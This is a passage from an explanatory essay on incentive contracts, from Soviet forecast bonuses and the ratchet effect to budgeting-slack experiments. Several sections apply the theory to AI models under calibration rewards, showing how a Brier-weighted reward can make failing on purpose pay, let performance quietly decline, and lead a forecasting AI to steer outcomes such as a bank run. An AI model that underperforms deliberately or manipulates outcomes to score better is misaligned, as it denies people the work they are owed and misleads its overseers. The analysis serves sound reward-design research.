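pay = A²/20 − (A − F)²/20

The payment is again an amount that depends on the result, minus a penalty for error. On a graph of pay against output, each contract is a straight line that touches a bowl-shaped curve from below at its own forecast. Gneiting and Raftery showed that every proper scoring rule for probabilities has this shape, so a menu of contracts and a scoring rule are closely related. Osband and Reichelstein's *Information-eliciting compensation schemes* (1985) similarly treats pay as a way to draw out what an agent knows.

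The Soviet bonus is also a menu, but each of its lines has a kink at the forecast, with pay rising by γ per unit up to that point and by α per unit beyond it. The kink leads the forecaster to report a percentile of the possible results. Straight lines would lead the forecaster to report the average, because expected pay along a straight line depends only on the average result. A ministry that wants to add up forecasts from many factories would do better with straight lines.

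An AI model that states its chance of success under a Brier-type reward also chooses from a menu. Suppose it earns 1 for success, minus the Brier score of its stated chance F. Its reward is then 1 − (1 − F)² = 2F − F² if it succeeds and −F² if it fails, so each F on the menu combines a fixed deduction of F² with a bonus of 2F for success. A forecast of 70% means a deduction of 0.49 and a bonus of 1.4 if it succeeds.

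### Failing on purpose

Once an agent has stated its forecast, the share is all it can still gain by succeeding. If the share is negative, the agent gains by failing.

An agent that earns only an accuracy bonus can have a reason to fail. Under the Brier score, an agent that forecasts a 30% chance of success loses 0.49 if it succeeds and 0.09 if it fails, so succeeding increases its loss by 0.40. It can guarantee a perfect score by forecasting 0% and failing on purpose. Similarly, a factory manager paid only for the accuracy of her forecast could forecast zero output, produce nothing, and receive full pay.

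The Soviet bonus avoids this as long as α is not negative, because the manager then never loses by producing more. The penalty for beating a forecast is β − α per extra unit, so the condition means that this penalty must not exceed β, the payment for a unit.

A principal who badly wanted accuracy might break this condition. Suppose he sets α at −0.5, β at 1 and γ at 3. The manager who expects between 100 and 140 units will discard anything above her forecast rather than pay the fine, so a surplus unit is worth 0 to her instead of −0.5. Replacing α with 0 in the formula gives p = 2/3. She forecasts about 113 units and throws away about 9 in an average year. If surplus units cost the ministry more to store than they are worth, it should want her to discard them. If the principal chose the rates only to get accurate forecasts, the discarded output is wasted.

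Even a positive α leaves her a mild incentive to hold back output. At the usual rates, a gearbox earns her 0.7 if she delivers it beyond her forecast and 1 if she forecast it. If gearboxes can be stored, she can hide this year's surplus and include it in next year's forecast. And if an extra unit takes more effort than α is worth to her, she will stop at the forecast even though she could have made more.

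### How much weight accuracy can bear

For a yes-or-no task, suppose the agent earns 1 for success minus k times the Brier score, where k sets how much accuracy counts. An agent with a chance p of success that tries, and states p, expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), so an honest attempt is worth

p − k × p(1 − p)

An agent that forecasts 0% and fails on purpose gets a payoff of 0. Attempting the task is better when k(1 − p) < 1, where p is the chance of success. This holds for every p above zero if k is at most 1. With a larger k, the agent does better by giving up on its harder tasks.

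| k | Expected reward for an honest attempt at a 30% chance | Failing on purpose pays more when the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | never |
| 1 | 0.09 | never |
| 1.25 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.12 | 50% |
| 4 | −0.54 | 75% |

An agent that learns by small steps faces a further problem. At k = 2, the value of an honest attempt falls as p rises from 0 to 25%, and rises only after that. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks of some kind, and forecasts this accurately, is therefore rewarded for becoming slightly worse at them, so its performance can decline without it ever planning to fail.

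Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general condition. Write win(F) for the reward when an agent states F and succeeds, and lose(F) for the reward when it states F and fails. Tan and colleagues want a scheme with three properties:

- as F rises, the reward for success never falls and the reward for failure never rises
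- stating one's true chance gives the best expected reward
- an agent that states its true chance never expects less from having a better chance

They call a scheme with all three properties "non-hackable", and they prove that a smooth scheme has them exactly when it meets two conditions. First, as F rises, win(F) must rise at a rate of (1 − F) × s(F) and lose(F) must fall at a rate of F × s(F), where s(F) is never negative. An honest forecast then maximizes the expected reward. Second, success must earn at least as much as failure at the lowest confidence. Under the first condition, the gap between the two rewards never shrinks as F rises, so success then earns at least as much as failure at every confidence level.

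For the Brier-based reward, s(F) is 2k, which meets the first condition. At F = 0, success earns 1 − k and failure earns 0, so the second condition fails when k exceeds 1. Tan and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Damani and colleagues with proving the case k = 1.

Tan and colleagues also describe these schemes as collections of bets, which makes the theorem easier to understand. Each bet has a threshold t. It gives 1 for success and takes away t/(1 − t) for failure, and declining it gives 0. An agent should accept the bet only if its chance of success is above t. A reward scheme can bundle many such bets, and an agent that states F accepts every bet with a threshold below F. An honest agent accepts only bets that favor it, so it never expects to lose by trying. Every non-hackable scheme is a bundle of such bets plus a constant for success and a constant for failure, where the constant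 for success is at least as large.

At k = 2, the reward is a bundle of bets minus a penalty of 1 for succeeding. For an agent with a 30% chance of success, the bets have an expected value of 0.18 and the expected penalty is 0.30, which gives the −0.12 in the table.

The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, fails the test at every weight, because its penalty for succeeding grows without limit as the stated chance of success approaches zero. With a weight of 0.5, an agent does better to fail on purpose at any task where its chance of success is below about 31%, but with a weight of 0.1 this is true only when the chance is below roughly 1 in 8,000, which few principals would notice.

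A principal can also choose which mistakes to punish most. The Brier score penalizes overstatement and understatement equally. Tan and colleagues include a scheme with win(F) = F and lose(F) = F + ln(1 − F). Under this scheme, an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of success loses nearly three times as much expected score by forecasting 90% as by forecasting 50%. They tested several such schemes in training.

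The theorem assumes that trying takes no effort. At k = 1, an attempt with an honest forecast has an expected reward of p², so a task with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.01, compared with 0.10 if the reward were for success alone. If the effort of an attempt is equivalent to losing 0.05 of reward, the agent will try only tasks with a chance above 22%, whereas a plain reward for success would lead it to try anything above 5%. A smaller k would weaken this effect, but it would also weaken the incentive to state the chance accurately.

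### A preference for predictable work

Suppose the manager can choose between two products. One will certainly yield 100 units. The other will yield 80 or 130 with equal probability, an average of 105. At the rates 0.7, 1 and 1.3, her pay is a constant plus 1 per unit, minus 0.3 for each unit of error. The safe product earns her 100 plus the constant. With the risky one, any forecast from 80 to 130 is equally good and will be off by 25 units on average, which costs her 7.5. Her expected pay is then 97.5 plus the constant, so she chooses the safe product, though it yields less on average.

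The bonus makes uncertain work less attractive to her even though she isn't risk averse in this example. She would choose the risky product only if it averaged more than 107.5 units.

The principal wants this if the rates match what a forecast is worth to him, because the manager then weighs predictability against output exactly as the principal would. For example, a tractor factory that gains 1 from each promised gearbox, gains 0.7 from each extra one and loses 1.3 for each missing one is also better off with a guaranteed 100 gearboxes.

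The manager's preference for the safe product is a fault if the principal set the gaps between the rates only to get honest forecasts, or if surprises cost him less than he pays the manager to avoid them. A ministry with 100 such factories, all making the same part and having good and bad years independently, would receive about 10,500 units from the risky product, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than 5%. The safe product would give it 10,000.

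A straight-line menu does not produce this preference for the safe product. Under the contracts with a share of F/10, expected pay depends only on average output, so a manager who doesn't mind risk expects 500 from the safe product and about 551 from the risky one. A principal who wants the most output and can tolerate unpredictable results therefore has a reason to choose a straight-line menu over the Soviet bonus.

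A similar problem arises with yes-or-no tasks that differ in value. Suppose an agent can choose an easy task, where success is certain and worth 1, or a hard task, where success has a 50% chance and is worth 2.1. Without a penalty for forecast error, the hard task has a slightly higher expected value, 1.05 against 1. Subtracting the Brier score lowers the hard task's expected value by 0.25 and leaves the easy task's unchanged, so the agent chooses the easy one. A principal who wants an AI model to attempt difficult problems should probably assign them himself, or make the penalty small compared with the value of success.

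### Forecasts that change the outcome

When a manager works overtime because she promised 130 units, her forecast has changed the outcome, which the principal welcomes. Such influence is less welcome when the forecaster is supposed to be a neutral observer. If a well-known forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank is more likely to fail.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers respond to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are honest, because each makes the chance of a run equal to the number announced. Under the Brier score,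 the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected penalty of 0.09. But with the paper's formula for how readers respond, the AI gets its lowest expected penalty, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run about 95%.

The cause is again the forecaster's share, which is the difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. The forecaster is neutral about the result only when the share is zero. But a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts must make the share rise with the forecast, so it can be zero at only one forecast. For the Brier score, that forecast is 50%. Above 50% the forecaster wants the event to happen, and below 50% the forecaster wants it not to.

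Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails to reward honesty in some situations where the forecast affects the outcome, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common, but the settings were artificial and offer little evidence of how strongly real forecasts affect events. For yes-or-no events where the forecast has limited influence, they show that a principal can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as he likes by making the forecaster's stake in the outcome small compared with the penalty for misstatement. They prove that this cannot work when there are more than two possible outcomes.

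Another remedy is to train the forecaster as if its forecasts had no influence on outcomes. The trainer collects outcomes, fits the forecast to them, publishes it, and repeats. If this process settles, the forecast matches the outcomes it produces. In the bank example, the forecast ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. Both forecasts are honest, but depositors would strongly prefer one outcome to the other.

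Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposed audits. In one of his models, the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose it moves 30% of the way and the event would otherwise have a 70% chance. With the Brier score, the best forecast is 85%, and the event then happens 74.5% of the time. Chan adds an expected fine that grows with the gap between the forecast and the original chance. A fine of twice the squared gap lowers the best forecast to 72.5%. Larger fines bring it closer to 70%, but with a strictly proper scoring rule the best forecast never equals the original chance unless that chance is 50%.

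Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule, paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying on the audit. The forecaster then has no stake in the event and avoids the fine by being honest. This is demanding for the auditor, who must be able to tell roughly what the forecaster should have said. Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the truth, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

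Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, have the forecaster predict the outcome under each possible decision. In their example, the government orders social distancing if the forecaster puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and otherwise does nothing. Distancing leads to few cases and doing nothing leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and both statements are true whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision.

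Boeken and colleagues prove that, under an ordinary scoring rule, a correct conditional forecast may not be the best one to give, because the forecaster can steer the decision towards the option that is easier to predict. Suppose cases are certain to be high without distancing, and distancing has a 60% chance of keeping them low. If the forecaster says so, the government orders distancing and the forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster falsely claims that distancing is useless, the government doesn't order it, so the claim is never tested. Cases are high, as forecast, and the penalty is zero.

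Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to pay the forecaster based on the decision-maker's outcome, plus a suitably scaled score from a proper scoring rule. Misleading the decision-maker would then lower the forecaster's pay too. As with a forecast bonus, pay depends on both the result and the forecast.

Their second solution is to score the forecaster on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the event's true chance given that forecast. The Brier score also penalizes the event's natural unpredictability, which is why the easy-to-predict option looked attractive. When the same event can happen twice independently, the product of the two errors, (F − A₁) × (F − A₂), is a suitable estimate because its average is the squared gap. An honest forecaster therefore expects a penalty of zero, however uncertain the event is.

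The same penalty could apply to an agent that attempts a task twice. An honest attempt would then have no expected penalty, and the agent would gain nothing by failing both times or choosing predictable work, however heavily the principal weighted accuracy. The two attempts would have to be independent. If the agent could arrange to succeed once and fail once, the two errors would have opposite signs, so their product would be negative and the penalty would become a reward.

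## Theory: the ratchet effect over several periods

The tentative target does not affect the manager's best forecast in a single year, but it matters a great deal over several years. If planners raise the target after a good result without changing the fund, each unit of the increase reduces her bonus by β in every year it lasts.

Suppose planners raise each of her later targets by a fraction λ of a unit for every extra unit she makes. If she correctly forecasts an extra unit, it earns her β today and costs her λβ in each later year. Let λ be 0.5 and the discount factor be 0.9, so that a rouble next year is worth 0.9 of a rouble today.

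| Years the higher target lasts | Later cost, as a multiple of today's gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.84 |

She still gains by making the unit if the increase lasts a year or two, but does better not to make it if the increase lasts three years or more. Taken literally, the five-year case implies that she would produce nothing. A real manager who did that would soon lose her job, so she would probably hold back as much output as she could explain.

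A manager who holds back output can still forecast accurately in every period. If she can make 120 units but has decided to stop at 105, she will forecast 105, make 105 and pay no error penalty. A ministry that checks only whether forecasts come true will find nothing wrong.

Planners might instead base the next target on her forecast and ignore her result. She can then make all 120 units and understate only the forecast, which costs her much less. At rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, forecasting one unit too low costs her 0.3 this year and saves her 0.45 next year, so she understates even if the higher target lasts only a year. Planners could prevent this by cutting α below 0.55, which raises the penalty for each unit above the forecast to more than 0.45. If the higher target lasts five years, no positive α is low enough.

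The size of λ depends partly on how uncertain the principal is about what a subordinate can achieve. *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect* (Hwang, 2018) models a principal who starts with a rough estimate and revises it after seeing one year's result. The weight on that result is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ measures the principal's initial uncertainty and σ measures how much luck moves results from year to year. The weight is 0.5 if τ equals σ and 0.8 if τ is twice σ. The ratchet effect is therefore strongest where the principal knows least, which is also where a forecast is most useful. In Hwang's model, noisier measures weaken the ratchet because the principal learns less from any one result. Letting the subordinate help set the target also weakens it, though it gives her a chance to haggle.

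### Planners who follow a rule

Snowberger followed his one-year analysis of the Soviet bonus with a two-period one, in which planners adjust the tentative target based on past performance and the firm responds. A two-year version of the example above includes only the first row of the table. The manager keeps 0.55 of the gain from an extra unit, so she produces the unit unless the effort outweighs that share for her.

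Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, took up the problem he had earlier set aside. In his model, an enterprise operates over many periods with uncertain results, and an explicit feedback rule sets its later targets based on its past performance. The enterprise weighs a higher reward now against more ambitious targets later, and Weitzman found that its best policy is easy to characterize.

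The strength of the ratchet effect depends on how far planners move the target each year. Suppose they move it half of the way from its old level to the latest result. An extra unit then raises the next target by 0.5, the one after by 0.25, and so on, as long as later results don't change. Her later losses add up to 0.82 of today's gain, however long she stays. She never gains by throwing output away, but she keeps only 0.18 of the reward for an extra unit that takes effort to produce. If planners moved the target only a tenth of the way, she would keep 0.53.

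This rule lowers the target after a bad year as readily as it raises the target after a good one, but real targets may not behave like that. *Target ratcheting (2015)* describes budgets whose targets rise after being beaten but do not fall after being missed. Under such a rule an increase persists, so its cost is closer to those in the table's later rows.

Some economists doubted that the ratchet must reduce output. Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, found that the orthodox Soviet bonus typically, but not always, leads a manager to produce below capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, found that when managers receive a fixed sum for reaching the target plus a reward for exceeding it, they understate their capacity only under certain conditions.

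A fixed sum can lead the manager either to raise output or to hold it back. The ordinary quota, for example, pays her $1,000 for reaching the target and $6 for each unit above it. Her target this year is 100 units, and she can make 120. Planners set next year's target 5% above this year's result to allow for rising productivity. Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* describes this kind of allowance in Soviet planning.

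If her capacity stays at 120, making 120 units this year sets next year's target at 126, which she will miss. She would lose $1,000 next year to earn an extra $36 this year, so she stops at 114. But if her capacity also grows by 5%, she can meet the target of 126. Each unit she makes this year then earns $6 and lowers next year's pay by $5.67 in today's money by raising the target, so she makes all 120. Next year she needs all 126 units to collect the $1,000, so she has a strong reason not to hold back.

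Bain and colleagues also argue that planners can use the ratchet to find out how fast average capacity is growing. In the example, a factory whose capacity grows by 5% or more produces at full capacity in both years, so its output grows as fast as its capacity. A factory whose capacity doesn't grow still raises its output from 114 to 120, or about 5%, so a planner could not infer its capacity growth from its output.

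The forecast bonus has no fixed sum, like the $1,000, that the manager loses if she misses by one unit. She can lower her forecast and accept a smaller bonus, so an unreachable target is less of a threat to her. But she also has no such sum to motivate her to keep her output up to the target.

### Planners who learn

A planner who always raises the target by a fixed fraction ignores the possibility that managers are holding back because of his rule. Roland and Szafarz (1990) objected that existing ratchet models made this kind of crude assumption about planners' expectations, and argued that the models should give planners rational expectations instead.

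Freixas and colleagues model a planner who deals with a factory for two years. The factory is either weak or strong, and only its manager knows which. Each year the planner offers a payment per unit plus or minus a fixed sum. He cannot promise in the first year what he will offer in the second, so in the second year he will use whatever he has learned.

Let a pay rate of 1 per unit equal what another unit is worth to the planner, after allowing for the cost of raising the money. Suppose that at this rate a weak factory makes 80 units and a strong one 120, with each unit taking more effort than the last. The planner deducts a fixed 40 from pay, which leaves the weak factory with no surplus once its effort is counted. The strong factory has two choices in the first year.

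| Strong factory's first-year output | Surplus in year 1 | Surplus in year 2, in today's money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 13.3 | 18 | 31.3 |

If the strong factory makes 120, the planner knows that it is strong and raises the deduction until it has no surplus left. If it makes 80 and the planner takes it for weak, it gives up 6.7 this year and gains 18 the next. The weak factory has no reason to mislead the planner, since it will have no surplus in the second year whatever he believes.

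A higher first-year rate makes hiding more expensive, because a strong factory that hides gives up more pay. To stop all hiding in this example, the planner would have to raise the rate to about 1.64, paying 64% more for each unit than it is worth to him. If all strong factories hide, he realizes that a factory making 80 may well be strong and offers a slightly lower rate in the second year, which makes hiding a little less rewarding. If half the factories are strong and each rouble he pays out costs society 1.25 roubles, all the strong ones hide at any first-year rate below about 1.58. Between 1.58 and 1.64, a strong factory hides some of the time.

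With those numbers, the planner does best to let strong factories hide their type. He sets the first-year rate at about 1.15, because a strong factory matches a weak one's output and a higher rate raises both. Each makes about 92 units. In the second year he lowers the rate to 0.96, and the weak factory makes 77 units while the strong one makes 115. If he could commit in advance, he would offer 0.96 in both years. Without commitment, strong factories make 23 fewer units in the first year and weak ones make 15 more, so average output that year is only about 4% lower.

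Freixas and colleagues prove that, if hiding costs more as the rate rises, the planner's best first-year rate is at least as high as it would be for a single year. They also find cases in which the planner should set terms that the weak factory will refuse, even though he would want it to operate if there were only one year. A strong factory would then have to shut down to pass as weak.

Changing the form of the bonus does not solve the problem. Freixas and colleagues report that under the Soviet bonus of 1971, firms may also hide how much they can produce. They leave open whether firms are less tempted to do so than under a linear scheme.

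### When there are many kinds of agent

A principal can tell two kinds of factory apart at a cost. But in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) show that if abilities vary continuously and the principal cannot commit to later schemes, no first-year scheme can tell all the types apart. In their model, a firm carries out a project each year for a regulator, who sees the project's cost but not how much of it is due to the firm's efficiency and how much to its effort.

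Suppose the regulator pays a fixed price and the firm keeps what it saves. The firm cuts its costs until saving another pound takes a pound's worth of effort. Letting costs rise slightly from that point loses the firm very little, because the effort it avoids is worth almost as much as the savings it gives up. If effort costs the firm half the square of the saving, with both in millions of pounds, an overrun of £100,000 loses it £5,000. But if the regulator concludes that the firm's costs are naturally £100,000 higher, it will add that amount to next year's price, which is worth £90,000 to the firm today. Every firm would therefore like to look slightly less efficient than it is.

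If the regulator paid efficient firms enough in the first year to reveal themselves, a less efficient firm could imitate them, collect the payment and leave before the regulator set second-year terms it could not meet. Because efficient firms are tempted to hide their efficiency and less efficient firms are tempted to imitate them, firms of different efficiency end up reporting the same cost.

This limits the menus of contracts described earlier, which offered a separate contract for every possible forecast. Laffont and Tirole find that when effort costs grow with the square of effort and a scheme sorts firms into ordered groups, the cost levels of any two groups must differ by at least a minimum amount, which rises with the discount factor. In the example, this minimum is £900,000. If firms differ by much less than that, sorting them into groups is no better for the regulator than setting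 one cost target for all of them.

Under a single target, efficient firms hold back effort and inefficient ones work harder than they would if the regulator knew everything. In one of Laffont and Tirole's cases, these effects cancel out, and average first-year effort is the same as under a regulator who could commit. Keren and colleagues also found, using a different approach, that a ratchet does not have to reduce output. Here the principal loses information about who could have done better. Laffont and Tirole conclude that principals in such relationships can give agents only weak incentives.

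Their argument still holds if a firm's efficiency changes slightly from year to year. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri extend the problem to a firm and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely. They find that when both are very patient and the firm thinks the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers the same contract to productive and unproductive workers.

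An agent can have a reason to hold back even when he knows no more about the job than his employer does. In Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, neither side knows how hard the job is. A worker who slacks produces less, and the employer, who cannot see the effort, concludes that the job is hard and offers easier terms. Paying more for results discourages slacking, but the worker then overworks in the first year and quits if the employer decides that the job is easy and toughens the terms.

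### Why principals do not commit

Freixas and colleagues point out that being able to commit never makes a principal worse off, because he could always commit to what he would have done anyway. Laffont and Tirole say that when the firm's efficiency stays the same, the regulator's best commitment is to offer the same scheme in both years and ignore what he learned in the first. In the factory example, this would improve the planner's total by about 2%.

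The planner may find the promise hard to keep. Once a strong factory has revealed itself, he can see exactly how much he is overpaying it. He may also leave his post, and his successor may not feel bound by the promise. Freixas and colleagues add that plans for many years and many factories are costly to write, and that a binding plan would have to anticipate what planners later learn from other sources.

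### Remedies and their costs

The planner can fix the tentative target for several years. Fixing only the rates is not enough, because the target would still rise. Suppose he fixes the target for five years and then resets it for the next five, with λ still 0.5. If he bases the new target only on the fifth year's result, the manager has no reason to hold back for four years but a strong reason in the fifth, when the later cost is 1.84 times the gain. If he bases it on the average of all five years, the cost is between 0.24 and 0.37 of the gain, depending on the year, so she never gains by holding output back. But a fixed target can go out of date. A factory that gets new machines in the second year collects a windfall until the sixth. The planner also has to resist resetting the target early. Linz reports that Soviet planners lengthened the plan period to five years during perestroika, and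 that this did not end the ratchet.

He could instead keep raising the target but add β to the fund for each unit of the increase. B − βT would then stay the same, and the manager would have no reason to fear a higher target. He would in effect be promising not to take back her gains, and he would give up those gains himself.

Another possibility is to base a factory's target on what other factories achieve. Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect*, give theory and evidence that including peers' past results in targets can reduce the problem. If the target followed the average of 100 similar factories, an extra unit at one of them would raise its own target by 0.005 instead of 0.5. But the factories have to be similar, or the target will be too easy for some and too hard for others. A small group of managers could also agree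 to hold back output.

When a manager is moved to another job, her successor faces the higher target. *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations (1987)* analyses workers who hide how productive their jobs are, and weighs the better incentives from transfers against the loss of job-specific skills. Transfers should help less if the manager is hiding her own ability, because her reputation would follow her to the next factory.

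A long-term contract can do more when conditions change a lot. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko and by Roberts on firms whose costs are drawn afresh every year. When such a firm signs, it knows no more than the regulator about later years, so a binding contract can be fully efficient from the second year on. If costs never change, the best contract only repeats the one-year scheme. Baron and Besanko also studied a weaker promise by the regulator to keep the firm and treat it fairly. This promise makes it possible again for firms to reveal their costs in the first year.

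According to *How do targets shape trust and motivation*, many organizations have an implicit agreement not to raise targets by the full amount of a good result, which lets people keep some of what their effort earned. To keep to this agreement, the principal has to be able to distinguish hard work from an easy year, because otherwise he doesn't know how much of the gain to leave out of the next target.

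Finally, the agent may be able to leave for another employer. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, argue that the state cannot make credible promises because it is the only employer of managers. A large enough private sector would make those promises credible, since managers could leave, and would give managers a reason to build a reputation for good results instead of hiding them. In the laboratory experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect, whether market conditions favored firms or workers.

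## Experiments with people

The theory makes two predictions that researchers can test on volunteers. Agents who know more than the principal should ask for less slack when a bonus rewards honest forecasts, and agents who expect a good result to raise their later targets should hold back output. Accounting researchers began experiments on slack in the 1980s, and economists began testing the ratchet effect in the late 1990s.

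### Does a forecast bonus reduce slack?

In the accounting experiments, a volunteer does a simple task, such as turning numbers into letters with a code, and proposes a "budget" for how much they will produce, which is the forecast, F. Accountants distinguish two kinds of pay rule. A truth-inducing rule is a forecast bonus whose three rates are in the right order. A slack-inducing rule rewards people for beating their budget but not for setting a high one.

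In *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, Stevens (2002) used a simple slack-inducing pay rule. Volunteers earned $1.35 per round, plus 5 cents for each unit they made above the budget. In the terms of a forecast bonus, α is 5 cents and β and γ are zero. Someone who can make 10 units earns $1.35 with an honest budget of 10 and $1.85 with a budget of zero.

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared the two kinds of rule in an experiment that also varied whether the superior knew what the subordinate could produce. When the superior didn't know, slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing rule. When the superior did know, the pay rule made no significant difference to slack. Perhaps people hesitate to propose a low budget to someone who knows they can produce more. If so, a forecast bonus is worth its cost only where the agent has private information, as the theory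 assumes. The effect of the pay rule on output also depended on whether the superior knew, so a principal choosing a rule has to consider output as well as slack.

The results also depend on how people feel about risk. Waller (1988) studied truth-inducing pay and risk preferences together in *Slack in participative budgeting*. According to Stevens's review of the earlier experiments, switching from slack-inducing to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral people. In theory, the switch should also reduce slack among risk-averse managers. They should forecast a little low under a forecast bonus, but still far above the zero that maximizes their pay under a slack-inducing rule.

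Part of the explanation may be that Waller's volunteers asked for little slack to begin with. Under the slack-inducing rule, they set their budgets on average at 80% of the output they expected, although a budget of zero would have paid the most. A better pay rule could remove at most the 20% that was slack, and much of that could easily have been a cautious person's margin for bad luck.

In an earlier experiment, Young (1985) also found that risk aversion was an important cause of slack. Telling the superior what the subordinate could produce did not significantly change slack, which does not fit well with the 1988 result. But subordinates whose capability Young disclosed reported more social pressure to be truthful, and those who reported more pressure built in less slack.

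In 1991, Chow, Cooper and Haddad tried a different remedy, setting a lower limit on each person's budget based on that person's past performance. By Stevens's account, this reduced slack as effectively as a truth-inducing pay scheme. The limit is itself a ratchet, because a good result now forces a higher budget later. This gives people an incentive to hold back, even though the limit may look harmless over a few rounds.

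Suppose Stevens's pay rule applied for three rounds and nobody could set a budget below their output in the previous round. Someone who makes 10 units every round earns a 50-cent bonus in the first round and nothing after that, because their budget can no longer be below 10 units. Someone who makes 10 units, then none, then 10 again earns the 50 cents twice. An experimenter who measures only slack would miss most of the damage, which is the output lost in the second round.

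Managers may exaggerate their forecasts if planners use them to allocate resources. *Using budgets for performance evaluation* reports an experiment in which slack disappeared when superiors used budgets both to judge performance and to allocate resources. Subordinates also worked harder and performed better. Slack probably disappeared because a low budget, though an easier target, now meant fewer resources. The temptations to forecast low for an easy target and high for more resources may not cancel out elsewhere. If the agent cares much more about resources than about an easy target, forecasts will be too high.

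In the same experiment, showing people their co-workers' budgets and performance also reduced slack, which gives superiors who don't allocate resources by budget a cheaper remedy.

### Why people ask for so little slack

Waller's volunteers were typical, and Chow and his co-authors found similar restraint in both of their experiments. A model in which people care only about money can't explain this. Under a rule like Stevens's, each unit of slack earns the same 5 cents, so a person who wants one unit of slack should want as many as possible. Someone who can make 10 units and sets a budget of 8 earns a bonus of 10 cents, but could have earned 50 cents by setting a budget of zero.

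Stevens suspected that the earlier experiments had exaggerated this restraint. Their volunteers worked by hand, and other people counted what they produced. The subordinates counted one another's output in the 1991 experiment, and the experimenters counted it in Waller's. Some volunteers may have been embarrassed to submit a budget that others would recognize as too low. The experiments also lasted only one to three rounds, which may have been too few for everyone to work out that a budget of zero paid best.

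His own experiment removed these problems as far as possible. He recruited 52 accounting students, who decoded numbers on a computer in private for five rounds. Six decoded numbers made one unit. An experimenter played the manager, who had to accept whatever budget the student proposed and could not change the pay rule. Stevens assigned the students at random to three conditions:

- the manager saw the student's budget and the student's output in the previous round
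- the manager saw only the budget
- the manager saw nothing

Students in the last condition had no one to impress and would learn from a few rounds of practice that a lower budget earned them more. Slack was higher in this experiment than in the earlier ones, which suggests that embarrassment or inexperience explained some of the earlier restraint. But even after five rounds, the students kept their slack well below the maximum.

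In Stevens's experiment, students who scored higher on a questionnaire about ethical responsibility before the task built in less slack. So did students who, in a second questionnaire after the task, expressed more concern about their reputation or about doing the right thing. Students worried less about their reputation when the manager could see less, but their ethical concern did not fall.

The personality measure is the better evidence because students completed it before they set any budget. A student who has just given up money by proposing an honest budget may well explain the choice afterwards as a matter of principle. Frederickson and Cloyd (1998) have the same problem, because they asked people why they had not set a budget of zero. Ethical concerns came out as the most important reason.

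Honesty also cost the students little. At 5 cents a unit, a student who could make 10 units a round would have gained $2.50 over the five rounds by always proposing zero. The experiment can't show whether that student would give up a tenth of a year's salary to be truthful. Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser (2001) studied honesty itself and reached a conclusion similar to Stevens's. They found that people often give up wealth to report their productive capability honestly.

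As the theory predicts, slack falls, at least for some people, when a forecast bonus replaces a rule that rewards low budgets. But people start with less slack than the theory assumes. Even when they were free to take as much as they wanted, they took only part of what was available. A principal who expects a forecast bonus to eliminate large exaggerations will therefore probably gain less than the model predicts.

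A principal who offers a menu of contracts pays every strong manager extra not to pose as a weak one, including any who would have reported honestly without the extra pay.

An average like Waller's 80% could mean that everyone understated their output by a fifth, or that four people in five were perfectly honest and the fifth proposed zero. How much the principal could save depends on which is true. Koford and Penno (1992), whom Stevens cites, modeled both kinds of population. If some people are ethical and others are not, the principal needs less costly controls as the proportion of ethical people rises. If everyone is ethical in some situations and not in others, the principal can gain by choosing accounting systems or codes of conduct that encourage honesty.

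Honesty may also make a forecast bonus less precise. A small misstatement costs a manager almost nothing. If volunteers will give up most of an available bonus to avoid a large misstatement, then a wish to keep a promise or appear modest could easily move a forecast by a few units.

### Holding back output in the laboratory

The ratchet effect is hard to isolate in a real workplace because a researcher would need to know how much people could have produced. There are many anecdotes, including one that Charness and colleagues quote from a tire plant worker, recorded by the sociologist Stanley Mathewson in 1931. Piece workers in one department had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company cut the rate. After that they kept their earnings to $7, although they could have done much more. But Charness and colleagues knew of only one econometric test, a study of farm leases by Allen and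 Lueck (1999), which found limited evidence of a ratchet effect in contracts that split the crop.

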